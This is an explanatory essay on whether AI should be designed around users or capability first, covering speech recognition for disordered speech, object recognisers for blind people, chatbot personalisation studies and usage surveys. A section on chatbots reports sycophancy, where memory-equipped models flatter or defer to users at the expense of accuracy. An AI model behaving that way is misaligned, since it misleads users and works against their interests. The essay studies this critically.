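For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience. They concluded that projects fail partly because people in industry often misunderstand or miscommunicate what problem AI should solve. For instance, a manager might ask for a model that sets a product's price without saying whether the aim is to sell the most units or earn the highest margin. Organisations also often lacked the necessary data.

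These interviews are useful because people who build AI rarely publish their failures. But engineers may be more willing to blame a manager for being vague than to blame their own model, and interviews with managers or users might have produced a different list.

People often quote an 80% failure rate alongside this study, but RAND didn't measure it and attributes it to "some estimates". Another popular figure, 85%, means different things in different papers. Yildirim and colleagues write that more than 85% of AI projects fail to create value for users and companies. In *Sketching AI Concepts*, by an overlapping team, more than 85% fail before deployment, which is a different claim because a deployed product can still be worthless to its users. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, include systems with serious ethical problems in their "about 85%".

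A high failure rate isn't always bad, either. A team that tries ten cheap prototypes and drops nine has failed 90% of the time, but it may be working as it should. None of these figures compares teams that studied their users with teams that didn't, so they aren't evidence that user research would have saved the projects.

Newer accounts describe the same problem. Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, writes that many tools never get past the pilot stage and suggests that involving communities from the start could be the key.

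### Reasons not to build

Sometimes it is best to build nothing. Raji and colleagues would rule out tasks that no model can do. Some are impossible in principle, such as detecting "criminality" in a photograph of a face, and others are impossible in practice because the data don't exist. Predictive policing needs accurate records of where crimes happen, but police records depend on which victims came forward and where officers were patrolling. A model could score well on held-out data from those records and still send officers to the wrong streets.

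A task that is impossible in practice may become possible later. Raji and colleagues class several medical tasks as impossible in practice because American health records are fragmented and full of errors. A better model may handle messy notes, although it can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down.

A team should also stop if nobody could act on the system's output, or if something simpler would solve the problem. Some ideas from the first intensive-care workshop didn't need AI, and Google cut needless journeys in Thailand by changing a referral rule. Hartman and colleagues recommend asking, before the research begins, whether AI is the right solution, because they think researchers too easily assume that it is.

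Jung and colleagues propose a more formal check. A team spends up to two hours comparing the benefits of 10 to 20 ideas with four risks: that the system won't work, will cost too much, put users off, or do unacceptable harm. Professionals who tried it were open to considering ethical risks this early, and they agreed on a choice. The study didn't follow the chosen ideas into use, so it can't show whether they would have succeeded.

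Refusing to build an AI tool can also cause harm. If a clinic turns down a useful tool, some patients may go without help, and those patients would not appear in any database of AI failures.

### Whose need counts?

People's wishes are an imperfect guide to their needs. The programmers METR studied believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and some of Penda's patients seemed content with medicines they shouldn't have received. Defenders of capability-first research also point out that people are unlikely to ask for something they have never imagined. Shao and colleagues add that workers may not know what AI can do, and may hide their real opinions if they fear for their jobs.

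Even well-informed people can want different things. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on, and they generally wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. An employer may want to automate the same tasks to save on wages. Customers could agree with either. The experts thought AI could handle most of a travel agent's computer tasks alone, which might suit a traveller who wants a cheap ticket but not one whose flight has just been cancelled. Shao and colleagues surveyed only the people who do the work, so a "red light" means that workers object to automating a task, even though customers might benefit from it.

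Better methods can reveal such conflicts without settling them. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 cards that prompt designers to weigh values such as autonomy against possible harms while an idea is still easy to change. Designers who tried the cards found them valuable but still had to decide for themselves whose interests came first.

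Whoever pays for an AI system often decides where it is needed. Raji and colleagues describe how Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract to automate its welfare system. Refusals then rose by 54%, and the governor kept the system going. An official who needed to cut spending might have called that a success. Applicants, who needed correct decisions, were not party to the contract.

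## Can AI be designed around one person instead of the average user?

Workers, employers and customers may want different things from the same system. Even when they all want the same thing, choosing the system with the best average score can leave some of them with one that works badly for them. Suppose a leaderboard ranks two speech recognisers by the share of spoken commands they get right. Recogniser A gets 95% right for nine users in ten but only 50% for the tenth, while Recogniser B gets 90% right for everyone. A's average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%, so it ranks above B, even though one user in ten can hardly use A.

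Choosing a recogniser for each person would beat using either one for everyone. If nine users got A and the tenth got B, the average accuracy would be 94.5%. To find out who needs B, each new user could read 20 commands to A and switch if it got fewer than 15 right. If the errors are independent, this test would leave about 2% of the people A serves badly with A, and it would move almost nobody else to B.

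A benchmark can also publish separate scores for different groups. If everyone A fails has the same accent, and the benchmark records accents, their 50% will appear in its own row. But if they are spread evenly across the recorded groups, every row will show 90.5%, which hides the problem.

Grouping users by diagnosis can hide large differences between them. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of recordings from people with conditions that affect speech, then tested it on new speakers. By diagnosis, the share of wrong characters ranged from 4.8% for Parkinson's disease to 8.6% for stroke. When they grouped speakers by how poorly a different recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed their speech, a similar model's error rate ranged from 1.2% in the easiest group to 16.4% in the hardest.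 Sorting by difficulty was bound to widen the range, but the results still show that a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether the system will work for a particular person.

Results for smaller groups are more specific but less certain. The stroke figure came from only four people, and its plausible range was 3% to 17%. To know how well a system works for one person, developers need data from that person, which they can also use to improve the system.

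### ORBIT: teaching a phone to recognise one's own things

An ordinary image classifier may recognise a remote control, but it won't identify which of three remotes works the television. The ORBIT project (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) collected videos for building recognisers that blind people can teach to identify their own belongings. In total, 77 blind and low-vision people used their phones to film 486 objects, including keys, wallets, guide canes and Braille readers. The researchers asked for videos because someone who can't see the screen is more likely to capture an object in a video than in a single photograph. Participants filmed each object alone in "clean" videos and among other things in "clutter" videos.

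The recogniser learns in two stages. Before release, developers train it on many people's objects so that it gets good at learning new ones from a few examples. Then a new user films their own things, and the recogniser adapts to those objects. When the user later points the phone at a room, the recogniser names the object in each frame.

One of the four methods that Massiceti and colleagues tested makes the second stage very quick. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and clips of the same object should land close together. For each object, the recogniser averages the positions of the user's clips. It labels a new frame with whichever object has the nearest average:

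predicted object = the object *p* with the smallest distance between *f*(new frame) and the average of *f*(clips of *p*)

Adding a set of keys only requires running the videos through the network, *f*, once. This takes about a hundredth of the computing that the slowest method needs, because the slowest method adjusts the network 50 times for each user. The quicker method would therefore suit a phone better.

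The researchers kept 17 people's videos out of training. The recogniser then learned from each person's clean videos and had to identify the same objects in that person's clutter videos. The four methods got only 50–54% of frames right. A perfect method would have scored about 95%, because the object was out of shot in the remaining frames. With the quick method, accuracy fell as low as 25% for some users. The 17 people averaged about nine objects each, so guessing would have scored around 11%.

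ORBIT is itself a benchmark, so developers can design for individuals and still use shared scores. However, those scores don't measure whether people find items such as their keys sooner.

Researchers still use the videos. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 clips of objects, sorted into 92 kinds, to test general-purpose models that handle images as well as text. A model that can name a wallet without any teaching is useful to a blind person, but it might not tell that person's wallet from a flatmate's. Supplying a few pictures with the question might be enough, but testing whether a model recognises kinds of object can't show whether it would be.

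### Project Euphonia and atypical speech

Google started Project Euphonia in 2018 to improve speech recognition for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Researchers usually measure recognisers by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) had 432 people each record at least 300 short phrases for *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*. A standard recogniser had a word error rate of 31%. Training it further on each person's own recordings reduced the rate to 4.6%, lower than that of expert human transcribers. The people with the most severe impairments gained the most.

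People read those phrases from a screen, and conversation is harder to recognise. Tobin, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech*, tested both kinds of speech with 27 people. For the group with severe impairments, personalisation cut the median error rate in conversation from 90% to 28%, which is still more than one error for every four words. In a pilot with eight of the 27, including some conversation in the training recordings lowered the error rate further, so what people record matters as well as how much.

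Some people with disordered speech need to record only a few minutes of it to personalise speech recognition. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) set a target error rate of 15% for household commands. At that rate, Google's voice assistant carries out about 80% of commands correctly. Of 195 speakers, 63% reached the target with three or four minutes of recordings, and 79% with about 20 minutes. The rest needed more recordings or might never have reached it.

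Google turned this research into an Android app, Project Relate, which builds a personal recogniser from 500 phrases. According to Google Research's *Help center*, the app isn't currently accepting new users, though existing users can keep it. The help page says the app becomes less useful if a person's voice is changing quickly, and may not work well for someone whose closest friends can't understand them. Google Research's *Project Euphonia* page now offers free tools for developers. People who want to contribute recordings are directed to the University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project, which shares its data with other researchers.

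### Have general-purpose recognisers caught up?

Recording hundreds of phrases is hardest for some of the people who need a personal recogniser most, such as those who tire easily or have trouble reading. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, therefore tried to improve the model that everybody uses. They added about 1,000 hours of Euphonia recordings to roughly 100,000 hours of other speech in one stage of training, with these results on atypical speech:

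| Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Large general model | 28.8% |
| Same model after training with Euphonia recordings added | 17.5% |
| Smaller, older model personalised to each speaker | 11.3% |

The extra recordings closed 64% of the gap between the general model and the personalised ones (11.3 of 17.5 points), without making the general model noticeably worse on typical speech. But the comparison favours the general model, which had about 14 times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Personalising the larger model might have widened the gap again.

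General speech recognisers have improved since 2021. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent systems on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. The best had a word error rate of 13.4%, far below the 31% from 2021, although the speakers and phrases were different. Further training on other people's impaired speech cut one system's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% for speakers it had never heard. Moure and colleagues also cite a system based on Google's Gemini that had an error rate of about 5% on a related test after receiving a few recordings from the same speaker.

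When Moure and colleagues described the speaker in words to ten of the systems, giving a diagnosis or a clinician's ratings of the speech, accuracy mostly stayed the same or got worse. In a check on two of them, a wrong description did no more harm than the right one, because the extra text affected both systems regardless of what it said about the speaker.

These averages also hide differences between people. On sentences that were new to their model, Nguyen and colleagues found that training on many impaired speakers reduced character errors from 2.4% to 1.9% for the people whose speech Whisper transcribed most accurately. For the 26 it transcribed least accurately, errors fell from 51.9% to 30.6%. People with mild impairments may no longer need a personal recogniser for many purposes, but those with severe ones probably still do. The model made far fewer errors on sentences it had seen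 in training (2.6%) than on new ones (6.4%), as happened with the mathematics questions that leaked into training data.

### One person's recordings and everyone else's

There is a good argument that personalisation depends on the large datasets its supporters complain about. Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal with cerebral palsy, has speech that strangers struggle to understand. His colleague Fernando Lobo learned to understand him over years of working together. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, describe how Condado adapted two sizes of Whisper to his own voice on a desktop computer. He used 765 recordings lasting 3 hours and 22 minutes. Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without having seen the others. The word error rates were:

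| | Before Condado's recordings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medium model | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| Large model | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training the medium model on three hours of Condado's speech cut its error by 32 points. Switching to the larger model without using the recordings cut error by 19 points, and combining the larger model with the recordings worked best. But the large model had already learned from about 5 million hours of audio, and three hours would have been far too little to train such a recogniser from scratch. The personal recognisers in the Euphonia conversation study were likewise trained first on 162,000 hours of ordinary speech, then on about ten hours per person.

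Data from similar people also help. Raja (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, adapted a speech recogniser first to other speakers with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, and then to one individual. With 128 recordings from that individual, it did about as well as a recogniser adapted only to the individual with 256 recordings.

A large dataset is less useful if it doesn't reflect what the person will do. Massiceti and colleagues also trained their four methods on Meta-Dataset, a collection of about 53 million mostly tidy images. After this training, the best method got 61% of frames right on blind people's clean videos. After training on videos from 44 blind and low-vision people, the best score was 71%.

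A speech recogniser for a very small task may need only one person's data. *Case Report* describes a small network that learned 13 words from 1,120 recordings of one woman, who had severe speech and language difficulties after a stroke. The network recognised 73% of her words, while professionals who knew her recognised 57%. A 13-word vocabulary could let her ask for a drink, but it is too small for a conversation.

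The defenders of large datasets are right that Condado's project depended on one. But training on 5 million hours of audio hadn't made Whisper usable for him, and making it usable took someone who knew what he needed. He built a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice after about two seconds, and has used it for tasks ranging from ordering coffee to explaining research ideas. Because the app speaks its output, it also changed which errors mattered. If the recogniser turns "I want ice cream" into "I want I scream", the word error rate is 50%, but the listener hears the right sentence. The app's only user so far is its designer, and nobody has compared its accuracy in conversation with its accuracy on sentences he reads aloud.

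Condado's recordings stay on computers he controls, which matters because a voice can reveal a health condition. Personalisation can also happen on the phone itself. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021), adapting a recogniser with 50 phrases per person raised the typical success rate for household commands from 40% to 81%.

### What people want from a chatbot

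Developers can check a speech recogniser's output against what the person said. They often have no such standard for a chatbot's replies, because people disagree about what a good answer is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking online workers from many countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then rated models' replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. Researchers usually pool such ratings, but PRISM links each one to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. The dataset concentrates on questions about values and on cultural controversies, where disagreement is common.

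Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers and 40% prefer full explanations. If developers train it on the pooled ratings, it may learn to give everyone short answers. A chatbot that remembered each person's preference could satisfy both groups. It is much less clear that a chatbot should adapt to a user's politics in the same way.

Most people who use language models have little influence over their design, but memory features give them some, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. People also seem to like personalised models, at least when developers do more than give the model a few facts about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of how personalisation affects people over several days, summarises a study by Kirk and colleagues on this. People in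 that study preferred models trained further on users' ratings to ordinary models, and also to models that only received information about the user with the question.

### Five days of personal advice

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and had them talk to it about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day for five days. One chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

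People noticed the personalisation but got little measurable benefit from it. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rate it as more useful and competent, and these gains were about the same with or without personalisation. Researchers who followed only users of the personalised chatbots might have attributed the gains to personalisation.

After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise were the more likely cause in that group.

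The evidence of harm is also mixed. In every group, people revealed more about themselves each day. The number of personal details rose fastest with the chatbot that remembered, although its users didn't report being more open. A survey of users would have missed this privacy risk. In a separate task, no group was more likely than the others to accept impossible suggestions from an AI. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and may be due to chance.

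Dependence on AI may have more to do with using a chatbot at all than with personalisation. After five days, people in the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot remembered them also felt less comfortable, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire did not. The trial was short and the researchers chose the topics, so it provides little evidence about someone who confides in the same chatbot for a year.

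Personal information can also help a chatbot influence people, though the two earlier studies that Akbulut and colleagues describe had different results. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising political arguments made only a small difference.

### When a chatbot agrees too much

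A chatbot that adapts to its user may also adapt to the user's mistakes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared chatbots with and without memories of their users. Those with memory used more deferential and agreeable language, whatever the user's background. They also tended to bring up personal details where they didn't belong, especially when their memory systems were more sophisticated. But the chatbots with memory had instructions to act as the user's friend, which might encourage agreement, and a chatbot can sound deferential without endorsing a false claim.

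The effect of personalisation on sycophancy varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building the profiles. Information about users didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, though other ways of personalising it might.

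It is also unclear whether the agreement comes from knowing the user or from having any profile at all. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes how to separate the two by testing a model with no profile, with the user's own profile and with that of a very different person. If the other person's profile produced just as much agreement as the user's own, the model would be reacting to the presence of a profile, much as the speech recognisers reacted to any added text.

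Developers can adapt a chatbot to a user's preferences and circumstances without making it defer to the user's beliefs. If a chatbot remembers that a user likes short answers, it can shorten its advice about a mole. It could also ask about the user's circumstances when they matter, such as the distance to the nearest clinic. But it should still recommend a biopsy when the signs call for one, even if it remembers that the user believes the mole is harmless.

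## Is it better to build capability first and find the uses later?

A blind person can teach a phone to recognise their keys only because phones, digital cameras and neural networks already existed, and none of those inventions began with a study of how people find their keys. Don Norman, a founder of human-centred design and former Apple executive, thinks most great inventions come about without such studies. In *Technology First, Needs Last* (2010), a column in *Interactions* magazine, he concluded that design research, the study of what people do and need, is great for improving existing kinds of product but "essentially useless" for breakthroughs.

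### Norman's ten inventions

Norman concluded that design research had contributed nothing to the aeroplane, the car, the telephone, radio, television, the computer, the personal computer, the internet, text messaging or the mobile phone. Technologists built these things because they could, and the needs grew over the following decades. People lived without indoor plumbing for thousands of years before they considered it essential.

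Even an inventor may be wrong about how an invention will be used. Edison started a phonograph company within months of inventing the machine and promoted it as the beginning of the paperless office. A competitor, Emile Berliner, saw that it was better suited to playing recorded music. Edison would probably not have learned this by interviewing office workers about their paperwork.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the ten inventions are older than design research, so it could not have contributed to them. The list also leaves out failures, though Norman discusses them openly. He estimates that 90–95% of radical innovations fail, and at Apple he saw an early digital camera and a pen-based computer fail because they were ahead of their time.

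Nobody has counted how often attempts that began with user research failed. Suppose inventors make 1,000 attempts that start from a technology and 20 that start from a study of users, and every attempt has a 4% chance of success. About 40 of the technology-first attempts will succeed, and there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that all 20 user-first attempts will fail. A historian could therefore easily find only technology-first successes even if both approaches worked equally well.

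Some inventors were their own users. Hewlett-Packard's marketing experts rejected the electronic calculator, but the company built it because Hewlett and Packard wanted one themselves.

Norman's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. The product-management writer Marty Cagan notes in *Technology First vs. Needs First* that the claim covers only big, society-changing innovations. Norman thinks companies gain more from small improvements, and that user research helps most with those. In a 2025 interview with Design Observer, he still said that "we must do design research, but we also have to do things".

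### Climbing the wrong hill

In *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, Norman and Verganti (2014) explain why studying users might fail to produce breakthroughs. They compare human-centred design to a blindfolded person trying to reach the top of a hill. The climber feels the ground in every direction, moves to the highest spot within reach, and repeats this until all the ground nearby is lower. Designers do the same when they test a prototype, keep the changes users find better, and test again.

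Suppose nine possible designs stand in a row, and each differs only slightly from its neighbours:

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

A team that starts at design 1 will move to 2 and then to 3, where it will stop because designs 2 and 4 are both worse. Design 8 is much better, but to reach it the team would have to go through designs 4 and 5, which users would reject. If a new technology lets another team start at design 6, its first product will score 5 and lose to the older one. Testing with users can then raise its score to 12. Norman and Verganti stress this last step because new technologies usually start out expensive and hard to use.

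Their best modern example is the Nintendo Wii. Research by Microsoft and Sony showed that expert players wanted more sophisticated virtual worlds, so both companies invested in faster processors. All the manufacturers knew about cheap motion sensors, but only Nintendo built a console around them. The Wii had worse graphics, but it let people play tennis by swinging an arm, and it attracted many people who had never considered themselves game players.

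Norman and Verganti blame user research for the rivals' mistake, but the rivals may simply have studied the wrong people. Families who had never bought a console might have explained what put them off. Another of Norman and Verganti's examples, a hospital scanner, came from years of research. While most manufacturers were trying to shorten scans with more powerful equipment, Philips consulted experts from distant fields and redesigned the scanner's surroundings to make the procedure less frightening for patients. Norman and Verganti accept that such research can lead to radical change, but doubt that closely observing people using today's products will. They also suggest developing several different prototypes at once, in the hope that one can eventually be made better than any refinement of the current design.

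Langrish (2014), in *Incremental Radical Innovation*, objects that evolution produces complex organs through small steps, and that ridges may connect what look like separate peaks. Norman and Verganti reply that a ridge helps only if it never dips. Neither side can measure the landscape of possible products, so the analogy can't settle the disagreement. Langrish also points out that the landscape can change: Concorde was the fastest airliner, but airlines came to care more about cost per passenger.

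Benchmark-driven development is also hill-climbing, since researchers keep whatever raises the score. They can get stuck in the same way, and the score may not measure what users care about. But a shared score lets researchers compare different approaches, which is how the ImageNet results revealed the strength of neural networks in 2012.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

AI researchers have their own argument against starting with people. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, systems built on researchers' own knowledge repeatedly improved at first, then levelled off and were overtaken by general methods that could use more computing power.

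In chess, most researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The reason is the falling price of computing. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with ten times the computing power, and that the price of computing halves every two years. On a fixed budget, the general program will catch up in 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6, years. This assumes that the expert program doesn't improve as computing gets cheaper. Sutton argues that such programs tend to benefit less from added computing power because the built-in knowledge complicates them.

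When Sutton describes the winning methods as a success over a "human-centric approach", he is criticising the habit of programming computers with researchers' theories of how people think, not human-centred design. His examples provide no evidence about whom a system should serve. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas the mole-classifier team had to find out how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. More computing might improve the classifier enormously, but the team would still have to find that out.

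Even when the goal is clear, the biggest general model doesn't always win. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how the chess program Stockfish fell behind Leela, which had learned through self-play on an enormous scale. Stockfish's developers borrowed Leela's technique, trained a model hundreds of times smaller, and added it to their own search program. Stockfish then beat Leela and can run on a phone. Sutton could reply that Stockfish won by search and learning, the two methods he recommends, but the case still shows that designing for one stable task can be worth more than a larger model.

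### Interfaces that a better model makes obsolete

Piras's *The Bitter Layout* (2025) extends Sutton's lesson to design. Many AI products now have the same layout, with a text box, a running conversation and a menu of models. Designers have complained about it for years. Piras compares the menu to Caps Lock, because both change what the same input does. But when a better model arrives, the company only has to add a line to the menu, whereas an interface tailored to the old model's abilities may need a complete redesign. Piras expects specialised interfaces to compete more easily once models are better than a particular use requires.

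Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a design can go out of date. Its early models lost track of their work, so engineers gave them a to-do list and, when that wasn't enough, an automatic reminder every five turns. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that the reminders hindered later models, which stuck to the list when they should have changed course. Anthropic replaced the list with a system that lets several AI agents share and change tasks.

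Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a second case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers wrote software to clear that text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the software became "dead weight".

Both features made up for weaknesses in a model, whereas features that make up for the limits of people should last longer. Users of Claude Code found it slow to answer the model's questions in plain text, and after two failed designs the engineers settled on a box of options that pauses the work until the user replies. A better model might ask fewer questions, but it won't make people read or type faster. Likewise, AI Consult's warnings have to arrive before a clinician has explained the plan to the patient, however good the model is. Anthropic still recommends asking users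 to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, though it is testing whether a second model can judge if a command is safe.

These are a company's accounts of its own product, and they don't measure how much users gained from each change. Designers can still draw on them to ask whether any given feature is there because of the model or because of the user.

### The argument from generality

The first step in ISO's version of human-centred design is to specify the users, their goals and their surroundings. The mole-classifier team can do this, but the developers of a model that can translate, tutor and write software cannot, because many of its uses won't exist until people have tried it. Even the survey by Shao and colleagues, which included 844 tasks, covered only work that people already do. Defenders of capability-first development conclude that the practical way to study the users of a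 general-purpose model is to release it and see how people use it.

The high failure rate of new ideas strengthens their case. Norman and Verganti cite an estimate that 96% of attempts at radical innovation fail. A company with one idea would then have a 4% chance of success. If 100 people each try a different idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Once a model exists, trying an idea may take an afternoon and cost almost nothing, so millions of people can look for uses that no design team would have thought of.

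But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it leaves out the failures. On average, 96 of the 100 people will have tried something that didn't work. A failed birthday poem hardly matters, but a wrong answer about how much medicine to give a child could be dangerous.

### What release has revealed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of what people do with a released model. It covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the study sampled 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. Software classified the messages so that researchers didn't have to read them.

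Non-work messages grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Most of that growth came from existing ChatGPT users, which fits the idea that people discover new uses as they go along. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, although both had featured heavily in public discussion of chatbots. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% did neither.

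Such broad categories can hide needs that matter locally. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They applied OpenAI's categories, then grouped similar conversations without preset labels. The second method revealed translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice, so a developer who saw only the category totals wouldn't know which kind of answer to test.

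Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves had grown from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. Their participants do small online jobs for pay, and two-thirds are men, so the figures don't describe whole populations. Still, the findings support both sides of the argument, because people found uses that suited them without waiting for a designer, but the company's categories were too coarse to show those uses.

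### Asking users as well as watching them

Records of conversations don't show what people did with the answers or how they felt about them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for also interviewing people. It has built a tool in which Claude conducts the interviews and human researchers analyse the results. The tool's first test covered 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work.

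AIgazine reports that 97% of the creative professionals said AI saved them time, but 70% faced judgement from their peers for using it. A developer would be unlikely to learn about that judgement from conversation records. Of the scientists, 79% were concerned about reliability, and 91% wanted help with hypotheses and experiments, which AI couldn't yet reliably provide. These answers could help a developer decide what to work on next.

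The interviews also differed from Claude's conversation records. Workers described 65% of their use as working together with AI rather than handing tasks over to it, but the records showed 47%. People may not notice how much they delegate. They may also rework the answers after leaving the chat, in which case the records would be misleading. Claims about time saved need similar caution, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

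Anthropic then used the tool on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries answered in 70 languages over seven days. Claude asked them what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had delivered, and what they feared, and it also sorted the answers about their wishes. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American freelancer describes how Claude pieced together a medical history and led to the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. This story can suggest a use worth testing, but it can't show how often Claude helps with a diagnosis or how often it misleads.

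The interviewees were all Claude users willing to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic offers the tool on its free and individual plans but not in its business products, so the interviews can easily miss people who use Claude only because their employer provides it.

### Who is missing

Studies of users can make a product look better than it is, because disappointed people stop using it and are left out of the study. Suppose 1,000 people want help appealing against a refused benefit. A chatbot attracts 300 of them, gives good advice to 240 and puts off the other 60. If the company surveys its remaining users a month later, all 240 may say they are satisfied, although the chatbot helped only 24% of the people who needed it. The survey also can't show whether the 700 who never tried it had no internet connection, didn't trust it or hadn't heard of it.

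A survey of the general public can reach some of these people. When Anthropic surveyed Americans, including people who don't use its products, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. A company that spoke only to its customers could badly underestimate that distrust.

Some harms stay hidden because the user doesn't know about them. In real life, the Oxford participant whom GPT-4o wrongly told to lie down in a dark room might have thanked it. Suppose dangerous advice occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and one affected user in 100 reports it. A million conversations would contain 100 dangerous answers and produce one report. The company would also expect one report if dangerous advice were a hundred times rarer and every affected user reported it, so it couldn't tell the two situations apart.

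A system can also create problems for people who never use it. The foreign students who lost their visas weren't customers of the company whose voice recognition marked them as cheats. If a pupil has a chatbot write an essay, the chatbot's records show a completed task, while the teacher spends the evening working out who wrote it. Somebody would have to ask the teacher about that time, because more data about the pupil's conversations wouldn't measure it.

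### A billion users and a flat 37%

By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year. Yet McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

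Supporters of building capability first can point to the billion users. No users studied in 2015 would have asked for ChatGPT, and people have found uses for it. But people can use a product without benefiting from it. Somebody who tries a chatbot three times a year because a manager recommended it counts towards Gallup's 53%, and only 16% of employees used AI daily. Developers have also been revising these products in response to users since launch, so their popularity doesn't show what capability alone would have achieved.

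The flat 37% may partly reflect companies installing AI that doesn't fit their work, as critics can argue, but profit is a poor measure of usefulness. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5% and competition lowers prices by the same amount, customers gain and profits may hardly change. Most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work, so any value they have won't appear in a company's accounts either. The 37% also counts companies without measuring the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain grew from $1,000 to $1 million would count once in both years.

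The effect could also be real but too small to notice. If the 16% who use AI daily each save half an hour of an eight-hour day, the workforce as a whole saves 1% of its time. Some of that will go into longer breaks or more careful work.

Neither figure comes from comparing companies that studied their users first with companies that didn't. A firm with many offices could make that comparison. It would give every office the same model, begin in half of them with a few weeks of observing how staff work, and compare the results after a year, including the cost of the observation.

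### Inventing a technology and deploying it in a clinic

Norman's argument applies to inventors, who often can't say who will use their invention. But a clinic choosing software knows that its users will be the staff and patients already on site. It also wants to improve an existing service, and Norman recommends user research for that kind of work.

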